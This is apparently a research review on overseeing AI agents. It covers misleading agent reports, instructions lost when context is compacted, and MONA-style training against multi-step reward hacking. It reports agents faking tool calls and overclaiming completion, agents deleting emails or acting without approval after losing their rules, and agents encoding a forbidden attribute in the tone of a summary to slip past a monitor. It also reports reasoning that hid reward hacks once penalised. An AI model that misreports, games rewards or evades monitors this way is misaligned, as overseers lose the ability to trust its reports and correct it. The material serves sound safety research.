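A misleading report may omit something important, contain an honest mistake, or deliberately misstate what happened. Smyth and colleagues can separate omissions from explicit false claims, although most of their judge's inconsistent labels were between those two categories. Yang and colleagues can identify many kinds of false or unsupported claim. Neither study can distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate misstatements, because a log shows what an agent did but not why it described its work as it did. Smyth and colleagues suggest that rewarding successful-looking reports in training could produce overclaiming, but they did not test this. The MCAIR probe also does not show whether a misstatement was deliberate, since its training labels recorded only whether the report matched the record.

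Agents can leave information out of their reports even when they still have it. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, but a reader who had only their reports could answer 52.0%. One agent had discovered that changing a password could cause a server error on some users' other devices, but its reports did not convey this. The agents still had most of the missing information, but that does not prove concealment, because any short report is selective. In more than half of the sampled gaps, the report mentioned the subject but gave too little detail to answer the question.

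Sometimes the agent did not write the report. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of the multi-agent system Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the controlling agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

The strongest sign of deliberate deception comes from an incident that Smyth and colleagues cite. Agents trying to cheat on a test expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and experimented with ways of altering them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The reason for a false report affects which safeguard will work. A better reporting template may help with careless omissions, but faked tool calls defeat any check that relies on a record the agent can edit.

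### Reviews that start from the last report

Suppose an agent reviews 240 contracts in January and 40 new ones in each later month. It reads four-fifths of every batch but reports that it has read them all. If each review starts from the last report, the auditor treats the earlier contracts as finished and asks only about the new ones. The agent leaves 48 contracts unread in January and eight more each month after that, for a total of 136 by December, yet no report shows a backlog. This is a baseline reset to the agent's own claim, which may never have been true. An auditor who compared the tool log with the full list of contracts would find the first 48 in January.

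The idea that false reports would build up this way is an inference, because none of the studies of overclaiming or unfaithful reports tracked a false claim's effect on later work. Yang and colleagues leave the question to future research.

The nearest test is *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026). Agents took turns at a game with hidden rules, and each left a short note for the next. When a note from one of the two strongest models stated a rule wrongly, the next note got it wrong again in 49% to 60% of cases and right in only 16% to 20%. However, wrong rules made up only 4% to 6% of the facts in later notes. The chains of agents lost far more through rules that no agent had yet worked out.

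Keeping the original evidence limits the damage from a false entry. In *MemDoctor* (2026), distorted entries in an agent's memory raised its failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when other records or the original images did. Without such evidence, false entries can come to outnumber true ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes a memory that became 99% false even though, after the first step, the agent wrote every false entry itself and in good faith.

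### Checking reports against records

Tool logs are the best check on claims about actions. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained no test run. A program could catch that false report, and could count unopened files as Smyth and colleagues did. But when an agent opens a file, the log shows only that the text reached the model, which may still have missed the fault in it. *AgentSWE* (2026) warns that an entry marked "completed" does not show that the files reached their intended state.

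File differences show only what the agent changed, so the auditor has to compare them with the original request to find changes it should have made but didn't. In the case where the agent updated only one control, the differences would confirm that edit but wouldn't show that the others had been missed.

Checking the end state can reveal gaps between an agent's report and its work. In *DeliverBench* (2026), an agent wrote a note recording a corrected payment, but the payment schedule still contained the old amount. An auditor who read only the note would think the correction was finished. However, the end state cannot show whether an agent read 240 proofs before approving them. A health check is also useful only if it tests the version the agent claims to have deployed.

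Even with all these records, Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records did not show the state of the work at the time.

Someone also has to read the records and act on them. Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For people, the volume of the records is a problem. In the study by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, reading the full terminal history raised the share of questions a reader could answer from 52.0% to 73.6%, but the history was nearly four times as long as the reports.

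An auditor with limited time should start with claims that work is complete. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

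## Rules lost when an agent summarises its own history

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, but she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

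Yue blamed context compaction, in which the harness replaces the agent's working history with a summary. The size of her inbox triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

This is Yue's own diagnosis, and it leaves some questions unanswered. She had earlier deleted the instructions she could find for the agent to be proactive, but wondered whether she had missed one. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she hadn't figured that part out. A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent carried on after it received new messages to stop.

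In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but never authorized a deletion. The researchers produced 20 summaries and resumed from each with five different wordings of "continue", for a total of 100 sessions.

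No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, the summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%). Both percentages are based on just 20 summaries.

The emails averaged about 340 tokens, so an agent would reach the threshold after roughly 290 of them. A trial run on 50 emails would use about 17,000 tokens and finish before compaction.

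### From full history to summary

Harnesses differ in the details, but compaction usually works as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction at a set threshold, typically 90–95% of what the model can process at once.
2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarize the session. The prompt in their experiments asks what the agent has done, which files it is changing, what comes next, and which user requests and constraints should persist.
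3. It discards the history.
4. It starts a fresh context with the developer's standing instructions, the summary, and an instruction to continue.
5. At the next threshold, the model summarizes the old summary together with the work done since.

In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, compaction shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. The length of the summary hardly depended on the length of the history. On one set of agent sessions, a model wrote 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one of 100,000. In a long session, a one-line rule therefore has to share almost the same space with far more material.

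An agent can recover much of what a summary leaves out, for example by opening files to check which ones it finished. It can't recover a rule this way if the user only typed it into the conversation. Once a summary omits the rule, nothing in the agent's context shows that it existed, and the next summary is based on text without it. This works like a baseline reset, because the agent's rules become those in the latest summary.

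### How often summaries drop rules

Salle and colleagues tested four models on three kinds of long task: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding command-line programs without their source code, and training small models. They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. They also compared ordinary self-summarization with four variants, in which the harness cleared old tool outputs, saved the full history to a file, removed the model's reasoning before summarizing, or had a smaller model write the summary.

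To prevent cheating, the program-building tasks required the agent to write an original implementation without copying the original program or using the internet. These three rules appeared only in the user's first message, which the harness discarded with everything else. A judge model checked every summary for each rule. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the prompt included a request for constraints that should persist.

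| Model | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 25% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 80% | 2.73 |

Some of the rise over a run may come from the mix of models. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run across the benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about five. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted. The later summaries therefore come mostly from the GPT models, which drop more rules. All four models are older than today's leading models, which may write better summaries.

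The judge seems reliable. A researcher labeled 110 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts and mostly agreed with it. When they disagreed, the judge had usually counted a rule as kept when the researcher had not, so the true losses are probably slightly higher than the judge's count.

The loss of rules was hard to see in task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can each process about a million tokens at once, scored much the same at every threshold, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. A company that judged these agents only by their finished work would not notice that the rules had gone. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a limit of 400,000 tokens, scored about 0.60 for reproducing papers at the higher thresholds but only 0.38 at the lowest.

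Some agents in the study cheated, but they began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. The study therefore does not show that losing the rules made agents cheat.

The researchers also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the constraints that specified a feature to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that an agent can continue without a rule about what not to touch.

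If every compaction removed 35.9% of the remaining instructions about how to work, about 26% would be left after three compactions. The real figure is probably higher, since the instructions that are easiest to drop would be lost first.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found much heavier losses. They inserted 15 constraints into long histories, and the methods they tested kept only 17% on average. That average includes several small open models and two methods that don't write a summary and kept almost nothing. The researchers also built many of the histories by joining separate conversations. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting. Neither study gives a rate that a company could assume for its own agents.

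Emphasizing a rule helped a little. Labeling it as an important constraint raised one model's retention from 24.4% to 38.3% on one set of histories. Summaries also tended to keep rules stated late in the session more often than those stated at the start, which is a problem for anyone who sets limits before work begins.

### What agents do without the rule

Losing a rule does no harm until the agent has a chance to break it. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested these two conditions separately in a simulated workplace where five models carried out legitimate tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or recovering lost files. The researchers varied whether the agent's context still contained the limits on its authority, whether the software offered an action that broke them, and whether the task was urgent. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed. The researchers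 counted a violation only if the forbidden action took effect.

| Limits in the agent's context | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Omitted | 0% | 55.0% |

Each figure covers 300 runs. Urgency made less difference than either of the other two conditions. In ten other kinds of work, all under time pressure and with a forbidden action available, agents broke the limits in 62% of runs when the context omitted those limits and in none when it kept them.

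The last comparison tested whether compaction itself was to blame. It used four kinds of work and 100 runs for each version of the context:

- With the full history, no agent broke the limits.
- With a summary that kept the limits, no agent broke them either.
- With a summary that omitted the limits, agents broke them in 87% of runs.

In one of these tasks, an agent prepares to restore an earlier version of a live service but must wait for the release owner's approval. The shorter summary included the goal and the availability of an earlier version, but left out the need for approval. The agent went ahead without approval in all 25 runs.

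Since the tasks and tools were the same, this is good evidence that the missing text caused the violations. But the 87% is not an estimate of how often compaction leads to violations, because Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose and chose four kinds of work in which agents had already broken them often. Agents also committed some violations even when the limits were kept (9.3% in the table).

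Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, let models write the summaries themselves. Each test begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does some ordinary work, the harness compacts the history, and the user then asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule. Seven models took each of the nine tests three times under every condition.

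| Condition | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| Rule given, then history compacted | 30% |
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule protected from compaction | 0% |

Results after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In tests of repeated compaction, violations rose to 78% after four rounds.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Because of their training, models mostly refuse requests that would break general safety rules, even without being given a rule. A safety test that uses only such requests would miss most of the loss. The purchasing agent's spending limit is an organization-specific rule.

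The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that changes the summarizing model should therefore retest the agent.

Chen deliberately made the summaries unusually short, so the 30% is also not a rate to expect in practice. When the length limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. Outsiders can also influence what a summary omits.

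### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most direct remedy is what Chen calls *constraint pinning*. The harness copies each rule into a protected buffer, reinserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, and no model broke a pinned rule in the main tests. Pinning also did not make agents too cautious. They completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the history.

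Pinning works only for rules stated in a form the harness can quote. A pinned rule must also change when its owner changes it, but an agent cannot reliably tell a genuine change from a false one if both reach it as text in the same context. Chen recommends a separate, trusted channel for such changes.

A person or a program must also pick out the rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a registry, which the harness appends to every summary. The registry captured 90–95% of the rules. In a test where the agent had to choose between a response that followed the rule and one that broke it, adding the registry raised the share of correct choices from about 54% to 93–96%.

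The procedure adds rules and filters out duplicates, but has no step for removing a rule that no longer applies. If Yue had approved some deletions, a registry that still listed the instruction to wait would have been out of date. The registry also stores only a one-sentence rewording of each rule and a short quotation as evidence, so a harness that needs the exact wording should keep the whole message.

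A simpler method is to keep the user's first message, as the harness in *RECAP* (2026) does by placing the new summary after the original task. This would have preserved the three rules in the program-building tasks, but it doesn't preserve rules that the user adds in later messages. It might not have preserved Yue's request, which began with "Check this inbox too", suggesting it was not her first.

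An agent can follow an inaccurate paraphrase of its instructions even when the original is still in its context. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied an agent that kept its original task word for word through every compaction. They traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent had carried out a specific entry in the summary, and in 15 of those the entry had restated the task with a different meaning. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes.

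Saving the full history to a file keeps every rule in principle, but the agent has to search the file to find a missing rule, and it has no particular reason to search if its summary doesn't mention one. When Salle and colleagues tried this method, it did not improve task scores, and they did not report whether it helped agents recover lost rules.

### Checking the summary before using it

A bad summary produces no error message. Once it has replaced the history, everything the agent does is consistent with it, including the mistakes. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to remove a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary changed the instruction to removing the function everywhere, and the agent did so.

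Slipstream therefore checks the summary before the harness discards any history. While one model writes the summary, the agent keeps working from the full history for a few more steps. A judge then compares the summary with those steps. If the agent relied on a fact or a plan that the summary lacks, the harness corrects the summary before using it. With two open models, this raised task accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction.

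The check covers only two to four steps on average. That was enough to reveal most of the errors that affected the agent's immediate work, but a rule may not affect what the agent does for hours. An agent that is still listing emails when compaction begins will take the same next three steps whether or not the summary includes an instruction to wait before deleting, so a summary that omits the instruction could still pass the check.

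Min and Chen check in the other direction, using a judge to look for the source of each entry in the summary. The harness then deletes entries that come from neither a tool's output nor the previous summary. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The check removes invented plans but cannot restore a missing rule, because it can only delete. The original task does not count as a source, because the agent still has it. If the user adds rules during a session, the harness would have to count the user's messages as sources, or it might delete those rules.

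Neither method directly checks whether the summary contains every rule the user has given. A judge model could check the summary against a list of the user's messages, much as Salle and colleagues did when they measured the losses, and the harness could add any missing rules before the agent resumes.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent's context

An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the instruction to the inbox agent immediately after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. In one session the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

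Limits enforced by software avoid this problem. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, no agent broke a limit in the 600 runs where the forbidden action was unavailable, even though the context omitted the limits in half of them. *ActPlane* (2026) applies the same idea through the operating system. A trusted process loads the rules before the agent starts, and they also cover any programs the agent launches. The agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken the ones it inherited, so the inherited rules hold no matter what a summary leaves out.

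For Yue's task, it would have been enough to let the agent read emails but not delete them. The user could then grant permission to delete after seeing the agent's suggestions. But the restriction has to cover every route to the same result. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

Many rules are hard to enforce with software. A program can block every deletion or any purchase above $100, but it cannot easily make an agent pause for review after each phase of work, because it would first have to recognize that a phase had ended. Summaries often lose instructions like this, so the agent's context still needs a protected copy of them. For deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to undo, a company should use both software blocks and protected copies of the rules.

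### The reviewer's copy of the instruction

A reviewer needs the original instruction because the agent's summary can misstate it. In one of the inbox sessions, the agent was asked to suggest deletions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails. A reviewer who compared those deletions only with the summary would have concluded that the agent was following its instructions.

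The reviewer should therefore take the instruction from a log of the user's messages that neither the agent nor the summarizing model can edit. An approval prompt that repeats the user's original words needs such a log too. So does an AI reviewer that reads the user's messages, if compaction would otherwise remove older messages from its input.

The reviewer needs more than the first message as a baseline, because users legitimately change their minds. The log should keep every message in full, with its time, so that the reviewer can tell which rules were in force when the agent acted. If the agent deleted an email at noon and the user allowed deletions at one o'clock, the deletion was still a violation.

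When a reviewer finds that a summary dropped a rule, restoring the rule protects only future work. The reviewer also has to check everything the agent has done since the compaction that dropped it, starting with any deletions that can still be reversed.

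## Training an agent on approval of its whole trajectory

A reviewer who sees through a misleading summary can stop the work it describes. If a developer also uses the reviewer's verdicts as training rewards, the verdicts change how the agent behaves on later tasks. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in runs that scored well, including early actions that only served to make the final summary look good.

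Suppose a developer trains the purchasing agent in a simulation. The agent earns 1 point for each approved rise in its spending limit and loses 1 point for putting the limit back to $1,000. At a review after 52 weeks, it loses 100 points if the limit is more than twice the original.

| Agent's behavior | Rises | Restoring the limit | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 14 rises | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
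| Takes all 52 rises | 52 | 0 | −100 | −48 |
| Takes all 52 rises, then restores the limit before the review | 52 | −1 | 0 | 51 |

If the review did not affect the reward, restoring the limit would lose the agent a point and gain it nothing. The agent would learn to take all 52 rises, and the reviewer would catch it. When the reward includes the reviewer's deduction, the agent can avoid the penalty by stopping early or by restoring the limit to hide the rises, and hiding them scores better. A more careful reviewer would also check what the agent spent, but training would then favor whatever that reviewer missed. Smyth and colleagues propose that a reward of this kind explains why deployed agents give misleading reports, but this has not been tested.

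### Rating actions instead of results

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes an agent, Arthur, with an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating, never aiming at a good final verdict. Hugh need not actually rate anything, so one person can oversee many agents. The imagined Hugh can also have hours to think, assistants and powerful computers.

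Arthur, the agent, chooses actions by how good they look beforehand rather than by their results. In chess, he plays the moves that Hugh, his overseer, would think are good, even if a stranger move would win. An action has to look good to both of them, so its quality is limited by whichever of them has the weaker judgment. But Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage under this approach. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and people will probably notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might fix it.

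Hugh's rating scale matters most when an action cannot be undone. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate driving onto a bridge that collapses −1,000, the expected rating falls to about −9, and Arthur finds another route.

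An overseer may also see everything an agent does without understanding it. Someone guarding a computer network could read every bit that crosses it and still not recognize an attack. If Hugh approves whatever looks harmless, Arthur has no reason to avoid harm that only Arthur can see, but if Hugh rejects whatever is hard to follow, Arthur has to give up actions that work for reasons nobody can yet explain. Asking Arthur to explain an action only partly helps, because an agent that wants a high rating will describe the action's advantages and not its faults. Rating whole sequences of actions would make the problem worse, because Arthur could then gain from early actions that affect how Hugh judges later ones.

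### What MONA optimizes

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. When an agent takes action i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximize:

reward for action i + γ × (reward for action i+1) + γ² × (reward for action i+2) + …

MONA trains it to maximize:

immediate reward for action i + overseer's approval of action i

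The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want, through at least two steps that are all necessary but not enough on their own. Taking 52 rises and then restoring the limit is an example. Under MONA, the agent's reward for restoring the limit consists of the immediate loss of 1 point and the overseer's opinion of that action. It doesn't include the 100 points the agent would save at the review.

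Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not those of later steps. It may therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

The overseer may base its opinion on a fixed rule, another model, the agent's own explanation or weeks of research, but it must not use the action's actual outcome. If the overseer waited for the year-end review before rating the restored limit, the reward would again include the 100 points, and the agent would again learn to hide what it had done.

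### Tests that were easy to pass

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The score for the code was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length, and was weighted ten times as heavily as the score for the tests.

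Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

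Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that did better on the tests it wrote and worse on tests it had never seen. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, so code that returned the list unchanged passed. The MONA agent solved the same problem by calling Python's sorting function.

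The ordinary agent's tests had started to narrow before the training curves clearly showed a problem, so someone reading the tests could have noticed the change earlier than someone watching the scores. After 300 to 400 steps, both agents wrote tests for a function that capitalizes the first and last letters of every word in a text. Apart from an empty string, the ordinary agent tested only single words, while the MONA agent included whole sentences.

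### Loan summaries that carried a hidden fact

A second experiment comes closer to a trajectory summary, because a later decision relied only on the agent's account of a case. The agent summarized an invented loan application, then used that summary to accept or reject it. A monitoring model penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality.

The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

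Across five seeds, the MONA agent scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary agent close to perfect. The monitor barely penalized either, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

The ordinary agent encoded applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favorably. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned about the thin margin. Neither summary mentioned nationality, so the monitor found no sign of it.

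The penalty for mentioning nationality does not seem to have taught the agent to hide it in the tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead, and the agent still hid it in the tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality. The reward for correct decisions was enough to make the agent pass the information on.

Another version used MONA but broke its rule about outcomes by making the overseer's approval of a summary depend on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. Agents quickly learned to influence the fixed copy through tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. A developer who rewards summaries according to whether a reviewer then approves the work would repeat this design, with the reviewer in place of the copy.

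In the third experiment, set in a gridworld, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the episode. The agent could score more than once by first blocking the camera with a box. The MONA agent did the job as intended, but agents that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera.

### Costs and later tests

A MONA agent collects less of the measured reward than an ordinary agent, almost by definition. It also misses good strategies that its overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder. Avoiding such moves in Go only makes an agent play worse, because the reward is exactly right. The reward in the programming experiment was wrong, and the MONA agent wrote better code despite its lower measured score.

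A MONA agent can outperform its overseer. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can choose a better action now than the expert would, even though the approval is based on the expert taking over afterwards. The researchers still advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they expected that people could detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

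*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested the gridworld with less perfect overseers. In the original released results, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Those results relied on approval calculated from an ideal solution, which Heath replaced with classifiers trained on examples. The best resulting agent also never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

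This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly used a single seed. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back.

Readers raised other doubts in the comments on a blog post about *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah. One asked whether an agent using a computer would just learn to impress its judges. Shah replied that an overseer who mistakenly approved a click on a restaurant's menu would see the history and could approve going back at the next step, so the agent might be inefficient but not useless. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which slightly relaxes the rule about outcomes. Another reader proposed comparing MONA with an overseer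 model that chooses every action itself, to show how much the trained agent adds. The researchers had not run that comparison, but pointed out that the MONA agents' true scores had risen during training.

### A penalty on written reasoning

MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, but it doesn't address rewards that act directly on the agent's account of its work. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

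The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model's training.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

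A reviewer who counted the terms would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become more common. If hacks rose by the same 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the fall, though it rests on two runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

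MONA would not have prevented this, because the reasoning and the solution can belong to the same step. The same applies to a trajectory summary if the developer rewards the agent for how the summary reads. The developer can avoid direct pressure on the text by rewarding only the work, or by having separate software write the summary. But if the developer then uses the verdict on that summary to reward the whole trajectory, the agent can still learn to choose actions that make an accurate summary look good. For example, it might split a large purchase into several small ones if the summary lists only large purchases.

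### Drift under approval of single steps

A reward for the whole trajectory can penalize the total rise, an advantage that MONA gives up. If the purchasing agent had no way to restore its limit or otherwise fool the review, ordinary training would teach it to stop after 14 rises. A MONA agent earns a point for every rise and isn't penalized for the total, so it will take all 52 if the overseer judges each request against last week's limit.

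Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that the path to a multi-step hack might be the one that "seems best to humans at each step". MONA removes the incentive to plan such a path, but an agent can follow one without planning it, as the purchasing agent does by asking for 5% every week.

The overseer can prevent this by foreseeing the total or, more simply, by keeping a running total. Under MONA, the overseer can't judge an action by what happens afterward, but it can still consider what happened before. An overseer who compares every proposed limit with the original $1,000 would reject the fifteenth rise. Training doesn't credit or blame the agent's earlier actions for that rejection, so it gives the agent no reason to tamper with the running total in advance. The agent does have a reason to understate the total in the request itself, so the figure should come from a recorder outside its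 control.

Counting works only for a quantity that somebody has thought to track. When an agent is gradually changing the argument of a report, the overseer has to predict where the edits are leading. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps too small to do unacceptable harm individually. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but they make this prediction harder because small changes can add up over more of them. Their experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they do not show how well an overseer would manage over hundreds.

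### Reviews kept out of training

A developer can run cumulative-outcome reviews without using the verdicts as rewards. Training then doesn't reward actions for leading to a good verdict. But the developer will probably still prefer to release a model that passes.

Suppose 10% of a developer's candidate models shape their summaries to please reviewers. Those models pass the review 90% of the time, and the others pass 30% of the time. Among the models that pass, the share that shape their summaries is:

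(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

If the developer builds each new generation from the models that passed, and the trait carries over, a second round of selection raises the share of models with the trait to 50% and a third raises it to 75%, even though no model was rewarded for passing.

Christiano's proposal similarly warns about searching through many possible agents and keeping those with the highest measured approval. The search may find agents that pursue the measure itself, and agents that earn approval in tests may not earn it elsewhere. Christiano later withdrew his conclusion that such a search probably could not produce approval-directed agents, but the point about measures applies to any selection by test results.

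Selection is still a much weaker pressure than training. It can favor only what some candidate already does, and choosing one model out of 20 provides at most about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20). A training run can apply a reward thousands of times and build up a behavior that starts small, as the narrowing tests showed. Farquhar and colleagues liken training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and note that training is generally more efficient than evolution at this. Keeping the review out of the reward therefore greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

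How much the review helps depends on what the developer does after a failure. If the developer keeps changing the training data and trying again until a model passes, the review becomes a slow, coarse reward. A developer can learn more from each failure, and rely less on the verdict, by finding out why the model failed and checking the full records to see whether the fix removed the fault. Approvals can also become a reward after release. If a company trains its next model on logs of users' approvals, every approval prompt becomes part of the reward, whether or not the users know it.

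Developers could also measure the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A simpler method is to audit the full records of a random sample of trajectories alongside the ordinary review of summaries. If successive models pass the summary review more often but the audit finds as many faults as before, only the summaries have improved.

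The loan experiment suggests another check, changing a fact that should not matter to see whether the verdict changes. This can expose a hidden signal even if nobody can tell how the summary carries it, but someone first has to suspect the right fact. Both checks are most reliable while the developer does not use them to choose models. Once they influence that choice, they come under the same selection pressure as the review, and the developer needs a fresh audit of them.
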